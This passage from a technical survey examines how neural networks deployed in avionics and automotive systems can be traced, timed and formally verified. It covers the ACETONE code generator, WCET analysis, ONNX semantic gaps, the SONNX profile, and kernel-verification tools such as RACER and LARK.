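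ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 for cars that use AI. It includes guidance on how far developers can rely on AI frameworks and tools. For industry in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can be applied to them. It contains no requirements, but ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add them.

### Which trace is impossible?

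Engineers disagree about whether traceability makes sense for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. They say EASA's guidance therefore focuses on tracing the data and the learning process. They also report that the FAA will expect developers to show that an AI system's decisions can be traced to requirements.

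Aravantinos and Diehl want to replace the old traces with new ones. They argue that a task suited to a neural network generally has no low-level requirements, because engineers who could break down "recognise pedestrians" into precise instructions could write the program themselves. In place of such requirements, they propose the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, which together determine the result. At the other end of the trace, they replace source code with the trained weights and the written description of the architecture.

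They suggest linking the data to the requirements through a *domain coverage model*, a list of the situations that the requirements cover. A requirement to recognise obstacles in towns might be divided into situations such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each picture in the training set would refer to one of them. A reviewer could then see if a situation is missing. But the trace only shows why a picture is in the set, not what any weight does.

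Both sides discuss the link between requirements and weights. Aravantinos and Diehl explicitly exclude binary code and its deployment on hardware from their proposal. After training, every weight is a fixed number, and software can record what happens to it whether or not anyone understands its purpose. The fact that weights are hard to interpret therefore doesn't justify omitting a trace from source model to executable.

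### The case for accepting an opaque stack

A developer might still argue that the trace is unnecessary if other evidence shows that the product is safe.

The developer can repeat all the source model's tests on the finished device, which is the traditional approach in aviation. Its advantage over comparing the two programs is that it directly checks whether the product meets its requirements. It covers the effects of rounding, compiler bugs and mistakes in the surrounding software, even when the developer doesn't know where those effects come from.

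But the results apply only to the tested inputs and build. Testing would probably miss a hidden trigger, and it cannot replace a sound WCET bound or a proof about every input in a region.

It is also hard to tell when the tests are sufficient. In conventional software, developers measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single input can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Structural coverage would be more useful for the runtime's code, which has many branches, but customers need the source code to measure it.

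NVIDIA can examine its own source code, so it could qualify its tools and give customers the results. Suppliers of certified GPU products already do this. Customers then don't each have to repeat the work, and the supplier has to show its code only to an independent assessor. However, the evidence normally covers particular versions, devices and settings, and a customer's engine may contain a combination of kernels that the supplier never tested. The customer also has to trust the assessment without seeing most of what it is based on.

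Without such an assessment, the developer could point to the tool's record in service. Valot and colleagues accept sufficient service experience as one ground for trusting a conversion tool, besides qualification or a review of the model before and after conversion. To show with 95% confidence that faults occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a company needs about 300,000 hours without a fault. A thousand devices could accumulate these hours in less than two weeks. But the hours count only if the devices run the same version under similar conditions, and only if someone would have noticed a fault. People report crashes, but usually not a slightly wrong estimate or a changed label.

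The developer can add an independent monitor, a simple, conventional program that checks the network's output and switches to a fallback if the output is implausible or late. For an aircraft that can weigh between 5 and 9 tonnes, the monitor would reject an estimate of 12 tonnes, whether the error came from a compiler bug, an incorrect network parameter or a broken sensor. Developers can write, trace and verify the monitor under DO-178C in the usual way.

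The same monitor would accept an estimate of 7.4 tonnes when the true weight is 7.0. To catch that error, it would need a second way to estimate the weight. A second method is possible for some tasks, but for others, such as recognising pedestrians in camera images, a reliable one would probably be another neural network. A monitor that is too strict keeps switching off a function that works.

The monitor may not save much work on the network either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. The fallback also has to be ready in time, and if the monitor waits until a result is late, little time may be left for another calculation. If both programs depend on the same GPU driver, a single fault there can stop both.

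## Can generated source code make the path traceable?

Developers who need the trace can use a *code generator* instead of a general-purpose runtime. The generator reads one trained network and writes a C program that computes only that network. Because every layer and array size is known in advance, the generator can give each loop a fixed number of passes and each intermediate result a fixed place in memory. If it also keeps the layers separate, an engineer can identify the lines of C that implement each one.

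*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a generator of this kind for aircraft software. The researchers come from ONERA, Airbus and IRIT, a computer-science institute in Toulouse. Valot and colleagues used the tool for their helicopter load estimator.

### From layers to C code

ACETONE accepts ONNX files and a few other formats. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. A parser creates an object for each layer that records its operation and its links to other layers. A scheduler then sorts the layers so that each comes after the ones that supply its inputs. Finally, the generator goes through the sorted list and fills in the names and sizes in a C template for each layer. Users can replace the standard templates with their own. Between the layers, the generator inserts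 short loops that copy one layer's output to the next layer's input.

The following simplified pseudocode shows what such a template could produce for a dense (fully connected) layer with 50 inputs, 10 neurons and a ReLU. It is not ACETONE's actual output.

```
/* Layer dense_3: 50 inputs, 10 neurons, ReLU */
for i = 0 to 9:
    sum = bias_3[i]
    for j = 0 to 49:
        sum = sum + input_3[j] * weight_3[i][j]
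    output_3[i] = max(sum, 0)
```

Everything in this fragment has a counterpart in the source model. The comment names the node in the graph, and the numbers 10 and 50 are the dimensions of its weight tensor. The constant `weight_3[4][17]` is the weight between input 17 and neuron 4, and the last line is the ReLU. An engineer can also start from a weight in the ONNX file and find the one line of C that uses it. A short script can check the C arrays against the ONNX tensors number by number, so nobody has to compare 500 weights by eye.

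The path stays traceable because the generator translates each layer in the description separately. In the earlier batch-normalisation example, TensorRT replaced the trained weight 2 with 6. A layer-by-layer generator would keep the 2 and put the normalisation in its own block of code, as long as the exporter had not already merged the normalisation into the weight.

The fragment also fixes the order of the 50 additions, which in TensorRT depends on which kernel was fastest. It fixes the layer's memory use too. At four bytes per number, the weights and biases take 2,040 bytes and the inputs and outputs take 240. An engineer can add up these figures for the whole network before running it.

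ACETONE could have bugs, but the C code it generates is readable, so reviewers can check the code against the model without trusting the tool. Under DO-178C, this makes verifying the output a realistic alternative to qualifying the tool.

### From C code to a time bound

The developer compiles the program with an ordinary C compiler and can then analyse the binary with OTAWA, an open-source toolbox for WCET analysis. Suppose that OTAWA finds that one pass of the inner loop takes at most 12 processor cycles and that the rest of each outer pass takes at most 30. The bound for the layer is then

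10 × (50 × 12 + 30) = 6,300 cycles.

The loop lengths are constants, so no input can make the loops run longer. If the compiler turns the ReLU into a branch, the analysis counts the slower side every time.

The calculation needs a timing model of the processor. OTAWA has none for the Texas Instruments chip with Arm Cortex-A15 cores on which the ACETONE team measures its programs, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues compiled the code for a different Arm-based chip, the LPC2138, and calculated bounds for that one. They acknowledge that these bounds cannot be compared with their measurements. A company would need a timing model of its own processor before it could use such a bound in a safety argument.

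*Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, 2021) gives early results for accuracy and time. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones.

| Network | Largest error | WCET bound (million cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hidden layers, ReLU, 64-bit numbers | 0 | 109,073 |
| 8 hidden layers, tanh, 64-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 111 |
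| Layers of 1 to 128 neurons, sigmoid, 32-bit numbers | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 270 |
| Layers of 5 to 128 neurons, ReLU, integers | 0 | 91 |
| ACAS Xu, larger network | 0.0046 | 137 |
| ACAS Xu, smaller network | 0 | 29 |

The error of 0.0046 may be harmless, though it looks out of place. It equals 19 × 2⁻¹², and 2⁻¹² is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from 2048 to 4096. If the network's outputs are that large, rounding in the last few digits would explain the error. The zeros apply only to the inputs the team tested.

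Outsiders can repeat the accuracy test with the commands in ONERA's public *ACETONE* repository. These generate the code for an ACAS Xu network and for LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and compare each network's generated code with the original on 1,000 inputs.

### How fast is the generated code?

The 2022 paper compared ACETONE with two other C code generators: Keras2c, which translates networks from the Keras training framework, and microTVM, the version of TVM for small devices. The artifact that De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues published with the paper covers code generation and the comparison of outputs, but not the timings. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) listed the test networks as ACAS Xu, LeNet, AlexNet and AudioNet, and conceded that the convolutional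 layers in ACETONE's first version "were not really efficient".

In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off for an older generator, Keras2C (a different tool, published in 2021, has almost the same name). They ran each network a million times on a Raspberry Pi 3, both as generated C and with TensorFlow Lite, Google's runtime for small devices. The largest network steers a model racing car. The table gives times in milliseconds.

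| Network | Connections | TensorFlow Lite, average | TensorFlow Lite, slowest | Generated C, average | Generated C, slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9 | 0.027 | 15.10 | 0.0023 | 0.06 |
| Wolf | 840 | 0.048 | 13.07 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
| Racing car | 24,320 | 0.096 | 2.27 | 0.98 | 1.40 |

For the racing car, the generated code was ten times slower than TensorFlow Lite on average, but its slowest run was faster than TensorFlow Lite's. TensorFlow Lite's slowest times depend little on the amount of arithmetic, since the network with nine connections had the longest delay. They more likely come from the runtime or the operating system. Pearce and colleagues call the slowest measured run the worst-case execution time (WCET), but a slower run may be possible.

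They also calculated real bounds on execution time for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. The car needs a new steering command every 100 milliseconds. With fixed-point numbers (integers with an implied decimal point), the bound was 82.8 milliseconds, so the car always meets its deadline. With floating-point numbers, it was 3,235 milliseconds, long enough for the car to travel almost eight metres at top speed. Choosing fixed-point numbers to meet the deadline changes the function that the network computes, so the developer must justify the change, as with any other quantization.

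### Faster convolutions

ACETONE's original convolution consisted of six nested loops. The later version rearranges the data so that the whole convolution becomes a single matrix multiplication. This can take a lot of memory. With 3 × 3 filters and 32 channels, each position needs 288 input values. For a 28 × 28 image, copying these values for every position produces a matrix of 225,792 numbers, nine times the 25,088 in the input. Another variant looks the values up indirectly instead of copying them. The user chooses the method when generating the code, whereas TensorRT would base the choice on a timing test.

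According to the 2023 presentation, matrix multiplication cut the measured time by 50% on average. A further version cut it by 98% by using vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and dividing the matrices into blocks that fit into the processor's cache. The final code would therefore need about 2% of the original time if the 98% is relative to the first version, or 1% if it is relative to the matrix multiplication version, though a gain that large also shows how slow the first version was.

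Blocks make timing analysis easier too. A 512 × 512 matrix of 32-bit numbers takes up a megabyte, far more than a typical first-level cache can hold, so its values keep displacing each other. Three blocks of 32 × 32 numbers need only 12 kilobytes and can stay in the cache while the processor works on them. In *A Predictable SIMD Library for GEMM Routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) give rules for choosing the block sizes and predict the number of cache misses, which force the processor to fetch data from slower memory. They report that predictability reduced performance by only 2.54% on average. They describe their results as preparation for a WCET analysis, so the library does not yet come with a bound.

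### Spreading a network over several cores

In 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues extended ACETONE to multi-core processors. They treat the network as a directed graph in which each node is a layer and each arrow is a transfer of data. Each layer has a worst-case execution time, and each transfer has a delay that applies only if the two layers run on different cores. ACETONE has to assign the layers to cores so that the whole network finishes as early as possible.

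Computing a layer twice can save time when a network runs on more than one core. Suppose layer A takes 2 milliseconds and feeds layers B and C, which take 3 each. Both feed layer D, which takes 1. On one core, the network needs 9 milliseconds. With a second core, transferring A's output between cores takes 2 milliseconds, and transferring B's or C's takes 1. If the first core computes A and B and the second computes C, then C starts after 4 milliseconds and ends after 7. B's result has arrived by then, so D can run on the second core and end after 8. If both cores compute A, neither has to wait for a transfer before starting B or C. Both layers end after 5 milliseconds, one of their results takes another millisecond to reach the other core, and D ends after 7.

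Finding the best schedule is hard for larger graphs, so the team uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best values that satisfy given conditions. For each layer and core, the solver determines whether the layer runs on that core and when it starts and ends. Each layer must run on at least one core, no core may run two layers at once, and no layer may start before its inputs have arrived.

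An earlier formulation by other researchers also had a variable for every possible transfer between a layer on one core and a layer on another. With 50 layers and four cores, there are up to 50 × 50 × 4 × 4 = 40,000 of these transfer variables, compared with 600 other variables in total. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues removed the transfer variables. In their version, a layer waits for the earliest copy of each input from another core, and no layer may have more copies than it has successors.

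They tested both versions on random graphs with a time limit of one hour. The old version found no solution, while the new one always found at least one for graphs of 20 and 50 nodes. With 50 nodes, though, the solver took at least 54 minutes on average and often reached the limit, and an hour was too short for 100 nodes. These results don't support the team's claim that the new version is efficient for up to several hundred nodes. A simpler method, which places one layer at a time and duplicates earlier layers where that helps, took at most about two minutes per graph and came close to the best schedules.

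The researchers used this simpler method for their test on a real network, a variant of the image classifier GoogLeNet, on four cores.

| Part of the network | WCET bound, one core | WCET bound, four cores | Reduction in bound | Reduction in measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion cycles | 8% | 8% |
| Part with parallel branches | 4.81 billion cycles | 2.60 billion cycles | 46% | 31% |

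The overall gain is small because two early convolutions account for 83% of the bound and have no parallel branches. In the chosen schedule, all four cores compute these layers redundantly to avoid transfers. A user can split a large convolution into branches before generating the code, but ACETONE does not do this automatically.

The four-core bound is also weaker than the single-core one. The researchers attribute the smaller measured gain to the time a core waits before it can reuse a transfer buffer. Their calculation apparently omits this wait, and it accounts for competition between cores for memory only through a general safety margin. In one of ten measurements, a layer that normally took about 500,000 cycles took much longer. The figures are a fair estimate of the benefit of parallel code, but an engineer could not use them as a guarantee.

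Parallel code also contains instructions to send, receive and wait for data, which have no counterpart in the source model. They are easy to find because ACETONE inserts them as separate, labelled steps. In the published example for a second core, the program receives data for the network's bottom branch but then applies the convolution to the variable for the top branch. This is probably a mistake in the listing rather than a fault in the generator. A reader can spot it in a minute, whereas finding the same mistake in a closed kernel would take a well-chosen test.

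### Aidge and a commercial generator

Aidge is a broader open-source platform that can train, quantize and export networks. About twenty French research and industry partners are developing it in a project that runs until 2027. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the platform should offer for certification. Every layer should keep the same identifier from the trained model to the generated source code, and repeating any step with the same settings should give exactly the same result. The paper calls its analysis preliminary and does not show that Aidge meets these goals.

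There is better evidence that Aidge's exports run on real devices. Aidge's *Benchmarks* page covers version 0.9.1 on a microcontroller, a Raspberry Pi 4 and two NVIDIA Jetson computers, with networks up to the size of ResNet-50. It reports time per layer, memory and energy use and, for some exports, accuracy. The times are measurements, not WCET bounds. All the tests ran on a single CPU core, although the page presents the Jetsons as GPU platforms. Aidge can also use kernels from other libraries, such as Arm's CMSIS, and the engineer then has to trace the computation through that library's code too.

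dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder* is a commercial generator for control units in vehicles. It produces C code for use in TargetLink, the company's software for developing control functions. dSPACE says customers can use this code "in a black-box manner", so that the network becomes one closed block in a larger design. That describes how the block fits into TargetLink and doesn't necessarily mean that the C code is unreadable. The tool also supports comparisons between the original model, the compiled code on a PC and the compiled code on the target processor. The last of these is a differential test of the kind described earlier, and a useful one because it runs on the actual type of chip. dSPACE's statements that the tool lowers integration risk and shortens development are vendor claims. A buyer who needs a trace from each layer to its code, or a WCET bound, would have to ask for evidence of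 both.

### The C compiler remains

A C compiler still translates the readable program from any of these generators into machine code. If the compiler optimises, it may merge loops, reorder instructions or remove variables, and the trace from the source model then ends at the C file. At DO-178C level A, the missing trace would mean extra verification.

The ACETONE team switches off compiler optimisation so that each C statement normally becomes its own short sequence of instructions, which an engineer can follow in a disassembler. Unoptimised code is slow, so in their matrix library De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues write the vector instructions by hand rather than rely on the compiler to generate them. The average overhead of 2.54% applies to this library, not to unoptimised C in general.

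This makes the compiler's work easier to check but does not prove it correct. The compiler also has some freedom in the arithmetic, because the C standard allows it to use fused multiply-add instructions unless the programmer forbids them. The WCET analysis is less exposed to such problems because OTAWA examines the machine code, which reflects whatever the compiler did. A compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would give stronger assurance about the computed values.

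### What about GPU speed?

The racing-car network took almost a millisecond per run on the Raspberry Pi. The 5G channel estimator has nine times as many weights, uses most of them many times per run, and has to keep up with half-millisecond time slots. The Raspberry Pi 3 is old and ACETONE's later code is much better, but sequential C on a CPU is still the wrong choice for some products.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues reply that aviation is only now moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not ready for special accelerators. They recommend their approach as a quick solution for small and medium-sized networks. This is reasonable for an aircraft function with a modest network and a deadline of a tenth of a second, but it doesn't help a car maker whose camera network needs a GPU.

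Some of the same researchers have also tried to make the path traceable on GPUs. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* extends NNEF, a model format similar to ONNX, so that developers can specify how to divide a trained network into parallel parts, and implements such a description in CUDA on an NVIDIA Xavier. An engineer can trace each part of the CUDA source to the model, which TensorRT does not allow. But the trace ends at the CUDA source, and the obstacles to a sound WCET bound on a GPU remain.

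### Large networks and transformers

ACETONE covers networks that process an input of fixed size in a fixed sequence of layers. That excludes recurrent networks such as Valot and colleagues' weight estimator. Language models are even harder to support, because their inputs vary in length and the data they store about earlier tokens (the KV cache) grows with the text. *Compiling AI Workloads for On Device Inference on Heterogeneous Systems using MLIR* reports that TensorFlow Lite cannot run current language models either, because it lacks a library to handle variable sizes and the KV cache.

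A static program can handle text of varying length if the developer sets a maximum length and reserves memory for it, but this can waste a lot of computation. Attention processes about 5,000 pairs of tokens for a text of 100 tokens and about 500,000 for one of 1,000, so a program with fixed loops for 1,000 tokens would do a hundred times the necessary attention work on a text of 100. The loops could stop early for short texts, but the WCET bound would still have to cover the maximum length.

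The C code for a network grows with its number of layers, so it can stay readable even if there are millions of weights, but fitting those weights on the device is a separate problem. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say the board's memory limits the size of their networks, and adding cores does not raise that limit. In 2023, the ACETONE team listed support for more types of network as future work, but the 2026 version still accepts only fully connected and convolutional ones. Aidge's benchmarks include no transformers either.

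## Can the translation be proved correct?

Readable C code lets an engineer check a translation by eye. A proof could show that the executable computes what the source model specifies for every possible input. But the proof requires an exact specification, and ONNX does not always provide one.

### Gaps in the ONNX text

ONNX defines ReLU as y = max(0, x), which is clear for ordinary numbers. But floating-point formats also include NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0. A programmer could write ReLU in C as `x > 0 ? x : 0` (if x is greater than 0, return x, otherwise 0) or as `x < 0 ? 0 : x`. The two versions agree for every ordinary number. But when x is NaN, both `x > 0` and `x < 0` are false, so the first version returns 0 and the second returns NaN. The formula permits both results, so a translation that follows it could either hide an earlier error or pass it on.

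Gaps can affect ordinary inputs too. The operator RoiAlign cuts a rectangle out of a grid of image features and samples it at regular points. Suppose the grid has a quarter of the image's resolution and the rectangle starts at image coordinate 10. On the grid, the rectangle starts at 10/4 = 2.5 if whole numbers mark the edges of cells, or at 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 if they mark the centres. Originally, there was no way to specify in a model which convention to use. ONNX's *03 Operators*, an undated presentation, mentions a new setting that corrects this half-pixel error. It also lists a "clear and unambiguous specification" among the project's goals.

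The meaning of an operator also depends on its version. The ONNX specification does not allow changes to a stable operator, so any new behaviour gets a new version number, and each model records the set of operators it uses. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 such sets, with 149 additions and 217 updates. By 2025, ONNX had 193 operators, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). ONNX defines some of them as small graphs of simpler operators, so fewer need their own definition.

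The lack of exact definitions already affects verifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) mathematically defines the language in which researchers state properties for verifiers to prove, but it does not define the meaning of the network itself. The ONNX standard would have to supply that definition.

### A safety profile for ONNX

The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is trying to fill that blank for safety-critical systems. Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry lead it, according to the institute's *Proposition stage IRT* (2025). The group is developing a profile, a version of ONNX with tighter rules. Jenn's conference abstract *SONNX* (2026) says the group wants to meet industrial safety requirements without diverging from the standard.

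For each operator, the group describes it in words, formulas and examples, and states any restrictions on the inputs. It then formalises the description in Why3, a tool in which programmers write a program and its specification, and automatic solvers try to prove that the program meets the specification. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code repository for one of the group's papers, shows how this works at two levels.

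For the addition of two 3 × 4 matrices, for example, the abstract level states only that each element of the result is the sum of the two elements at the same position. The concrete level is a program that works on arrays as C stores them, one row after another. If rows, columns and positions are counted from 0, the element in row 1 and column 2 is at position 1 × 4 + 2 = 6. The proof has to show that the program fills all twelve positions with the right sums and never reads or writes outside the arrays. Why3 then generates C code from the concrete program.

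The repository's documentation lists addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication, and there is a formal specification of logistic regression (a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid). These are a small part of ONNX. The proofs cover only the Why3 programs, so a user still has to trust the C code generator and the C compiler.

Proofs about whole networks also need a definition of the graph. Critical Software, a member of the group, describes a second 2026 paper on this subject in its announcement *Dependable AI*. The paper defines a graph abstractly, without fixing the order in which the operations run. The team proved that the concrete program, which does fix the order, always gives the same, correct result. The company suggests using the verified operators and graphs as a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. That would improve on the usual comparison with PyTorch,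 whose own kernels may contain bugs, but it would still test only selected inputs.

In a later student project, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro annotated C code generated from Why3 for checking with Frama-C, a tool that proves properties of C programs. According to slides published by HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, Frama-C proved all 325 required statements, taking less than a second each on average. The proofs rule out invalid memory accesses and show that the network's 27 intermediate buffers never overlap. The project proved the correctness of results for only some operators, including ReLU and matrix multiplication.

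### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Once the source has an exact meaning, there are two ways to show that a compiler preserves it. One is to prove the compiler correct once, for every program it will translate. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy described in 2009. He and his colleagues wrote most of it in Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They proved that if CompCert translates a C program whose behaviour the C language defines, the assembly code behaves as the program prescribes.

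The theorem also covers floating-point arithmetic. CompCert doesn't reorder additions or introduce fused multiply-adds on its own, so the assembly code rounds exactly as the C program specifies. Using CompCert would close much of the gap that ACETONE's developers now deal with by switching off optimisation. CompCert also supports PowerPC, the processor family used in Valot and colleagues' helicopter test. But the theorem doesn't cover the assembler that turns the assembly code into binary, and CompCert can't generate code for GPUs.

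Every new optimisation requires a new proof, so CompCert has fewer optimisations than ordinary compilers. Tensor compilers depend far more on optimisation. *From models to Implementations*, a workshop programme from the European chip design conference DATE, notes that compiling for speed and compiling for provable conformance need very different techniques.

The alternative is *translation validation*, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998. The compiler remains unproved, but after each compilation a separate checker tries to prove that the output is equivalent to the input. The developers can change the compiler freely, and the checker doesn't need its source code. But the user must repeat the check after every build, and a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the output is wrong, because the checker may have missed a valid proof.

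Translation validation seems well suited to a closed compiler such as TensorRT's builder, but it requires exact semantics for both the input and the output, and NVIDIA publishes none for its machine code.

### A proof for batch normalisation

Folding batch normalisation into a convolution is a typical step to prove. The earlier example had a single weight, but each output value of a real convolution is a sum of *n* products plus a bias. With the normalisation, it is

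y = γ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b − μ)/σ + β.

The compiler replaces each weight *wᵢ* with w′ᵢ = γwᵢ/σ and the bias with b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The new layer computes

w′₁x₁ + … + w′ₙxₙ + b′
= (γ/σ)(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) + γ(b − μ)/σ + β
= γ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b − μ)/σ + β
= y.

The proof requires only the ordinary rules of algebra and a nonzero σ, which the small constant in σ's definition ensures. It holds for any number of inputs, any weights and any image, so a compiler developer needs to do it only once.

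But it holds only for real numbers. Rounding breaks the step that takes γ/σ out of the sum. For example, with a single weight of 1, γ = 1, σ = 41, and *b*, μ and β all zero, the original network computes 41/41 = 1 for an input of 41. The folded network stores the weight 1/41, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds down. Multiplying this weight by 41 and rounding again gives 0.99999994.

A proof could bound the difference instead. Each folded weight requires a multiplication and a division, so its relative error is at most about 2u, where *u* is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. This changes the weighted sum by at most about 0.000012% of the sum of the products' absolute values. The new bias and the additions also introduce small errors, and the earlier bound covers the additions in any order. An engineer could combine these into an error bound for the layer, but would have to know which number format the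 kernel actually uses.

### Rewrites and intermediate code

This folding is an example of what compiler developers call a *graph rewrite*. *TensorRight* (2025) presents a tool that verifies rewrites automatically. *Axon* (2026) describes an optimiser that checks each of its own transformations with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Axon treats a matrix as an unknown function from row and column numbers to real numbers. To check that a compiler may swap a ReLU and a transposition, for instance, the solver searches for a matrix and a position where the two orders give different values. If none can exist, the swap is safe for every matrix of any size, because the dimensions are also unknowns.

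A checker that proves rewrites correct over the real numbers can accept one that changes what a program returns. It would accept the softmax bug described earlier, for instance, because the probabilities add up to exactly 1 in real arithmetic.

After the graph rewrites, many tensor compilers represent the program in MLIR, a framework for building intermediate languages. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) introduces Trivet, which uses MLIR's version of LLVM's intermediate code. Trivet translates the code before and after an optimisation into Lean, another proof assistant. A language model then tries to prove that the change is valid or to find a counterexample. Lean checks the result, so the model can't make Trivet accept a false proof. But Trivet doesn't yet support memory operations, floating-point arithmetic or more complicated loops. A compiled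 convolution uses memory, loops and usually floating-point numbers, so Trivet can't check one.

Other researchers have worked on different parts of such compilers. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) cites a verified generator of loop code from 2021 and work from 2022 on translation validation for Halide, an image-processing language.

### Finding bugs in GPU kernels

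A kernel can be wrong even if the graph is right. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) presents a tool that compares a kernel with a trusted reference kernel for the same operation, both compiled to PTX. The tool runs them on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. If one kernel returns (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², an algebra program simplifies the difference to zero, which proves them equal for all values of x and y. The tool reports that the kernels are equivalent, that they differ (with an input on which they do), or that the result is inconclusive.

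The formulas soon become very large. A simple version of the method couldn't finish a softmax on a 4 × 64 table within ten minutes. RACER therefore groups outputs that have the same form, proves one from each group, and applies the proof to the others by renaming the inputs. It also rejects programs in which it can't determine the order of the threads' memory accesses.

Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown, and maintainers have confirmed 41 so far. One kernel for multi-head attention, which should process several sets of data separately, used the first set every time. Another added its result to memory that nobody had set to zero, so it gave the right answer only if the memory happened to contain zeros.

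One of the bugs could escape an ordinary comparison of outputs. A normalisation kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant. To recover the variance, it should compute 1/r² − ε, but it adds ε instead and gets v + 2ε. With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, an error small enough to pass as rounding. For an input that hardly varies, with v = 0.00001, the result is three times too large. RACER detects the wrong sign because it works with exact formulas and doesn't need a tolerance.

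According to Vu and Tan, even an ideal differential test could have found only 47 of the 82 bugs. NVIDIA's memory checker found 18, and Volta, the tool from *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), found 9. This comparison favours RACER because it counts only bugs that RACER found.

These were mostly mistakes by the people who wrote the kernels, so they don't show how often compilers introduce errors. They still matter for deployment because open runtimes call many such hand-written kernels. RACER could not check a kernel that comes only as machine code, as NVIDIA's library kernels often do.

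### What a LARK certificate states

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger result in *LARK*. Their system compares a GPU kernel with a PyTorch program instead of another kernel, and Lean checks the whole proof. It accepts kernels written in PTX, CUDA and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA C++. If the proof succeeds, LARK issues a certificate that anyone can recheck with standard Lean software.

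The certificate covers every input of the declared size and every initial GPU state with that input in the agreed place. It states that in all these cases the kernel finishes without a fault or a *data race* (one thread changing a value while another is using it), and that the output area then contains exactly what the PyTorch program specifies, calculated with real numbers. A kernel that works only if memory happens to contain zeros can't get a certificate, because the initial states covered include ones with other values.

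LARK first shows that no two threads conflict between one synchronisation point and the next, so the order in which they run doesn't matter and the rest of the proof can treat them as running one after another. Next, a language model divides the kernel into segments, for example by describing a repeated group of instructions as a loop, and proves that the segmented version is equivalent to the original. Finally, the model proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch function. Lean rejects any proof in which the model makes a mistake.

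In one example, a kernel of about 300 lines copies small blocks of matrices into fast memory to multiply them. It is missing one synchronisation instruction, so a thread could overwrite a block while another is still reading it. The kernel might pass every test on a GPU where the reads happen to finish first. LARK can't prove that the threads don't conflict, and it reports two threads that do and the memory location where the conflict occurs.

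A certificate does not cover accesses outside the agreed memory areas. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so a kernel could write past the end of its output and still pass. RACER does check for such writes.

### What users still have to trust

Zhang and colleagues attach a list of assumptions to every certificate. The table gives the main ones.

| Assumption | Grounds for accepting it |
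|---|---|
| LARK's model of the GPU is adequate | Expert review |
| If threads don't conflict, their order doesn't matter | Earlier research, not proved again in Lean |
| Each GPU operation has the right definition | Comparison with real GPUs on random inputs |
| The Lean version of the PyTorch program is right | Tests on random inputs |
| Approximate instructions return exact values | None; the report declares it as a simplification |
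| The sizes, memory layout and launch settings describe the task | The user reads them in the report |
| Lean works correctly | Its use and review outside LARK |

The comparison with real GPUs exposed a mistake in one definition, where the developers had written eˣ for an instruction that computes 2ˣ. Had the mistake remained, LARK could have produced correct proofs about the wrong operation.

LARK also has to read the kernel correctly. To check this, it prints its internal version of the kernel back as text and requires that text to match the original byte for byte. For PTX, a user therefore has to trust a 320-line printing routine instead of a 1,405-line reading routine.

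Users who rely on a certificate about PTX code also have to trust NVIDIA's compiler from PTX to machine code. The developers' hardware tests covered individual operations, so they might not reveal a bug that appears only when the compiler optimises a whole kernel.

### LARK and floating-point arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude rounding, overflow and the order of additions from the proof. LARK could therefore certify a kernel that returns 2048 instead of 2050 for the 16-bit sum in the first section. It could also certify a kernel whose sum should be 70,000, although the largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504 and the hardware would return infinity.

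The report therefore includes an ordinary numerical test on a GPU, with its tolerance. The test is useful evidence but has the same limits as the other differential tests. A certificate rules out a wrong index or a missing term for every input. It doesn't establish that the program that runs preserves semantics, because nobody has proved a bound on the rounding error.

### How far LARK works in practice

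The researchers tested LARK on twelve single-operation kernels, each in three languages. With GLM 5.3, the best of the four models they used for these tasks, LARK certified 10 of the 12 kernels in PTX, 9 in CUDA and 10 in HIP. No model could complete the proof for one type of convolution. With a stronger model, Opus 5.5, LARK certified all five PTX kernels that combine several operations, including attention.

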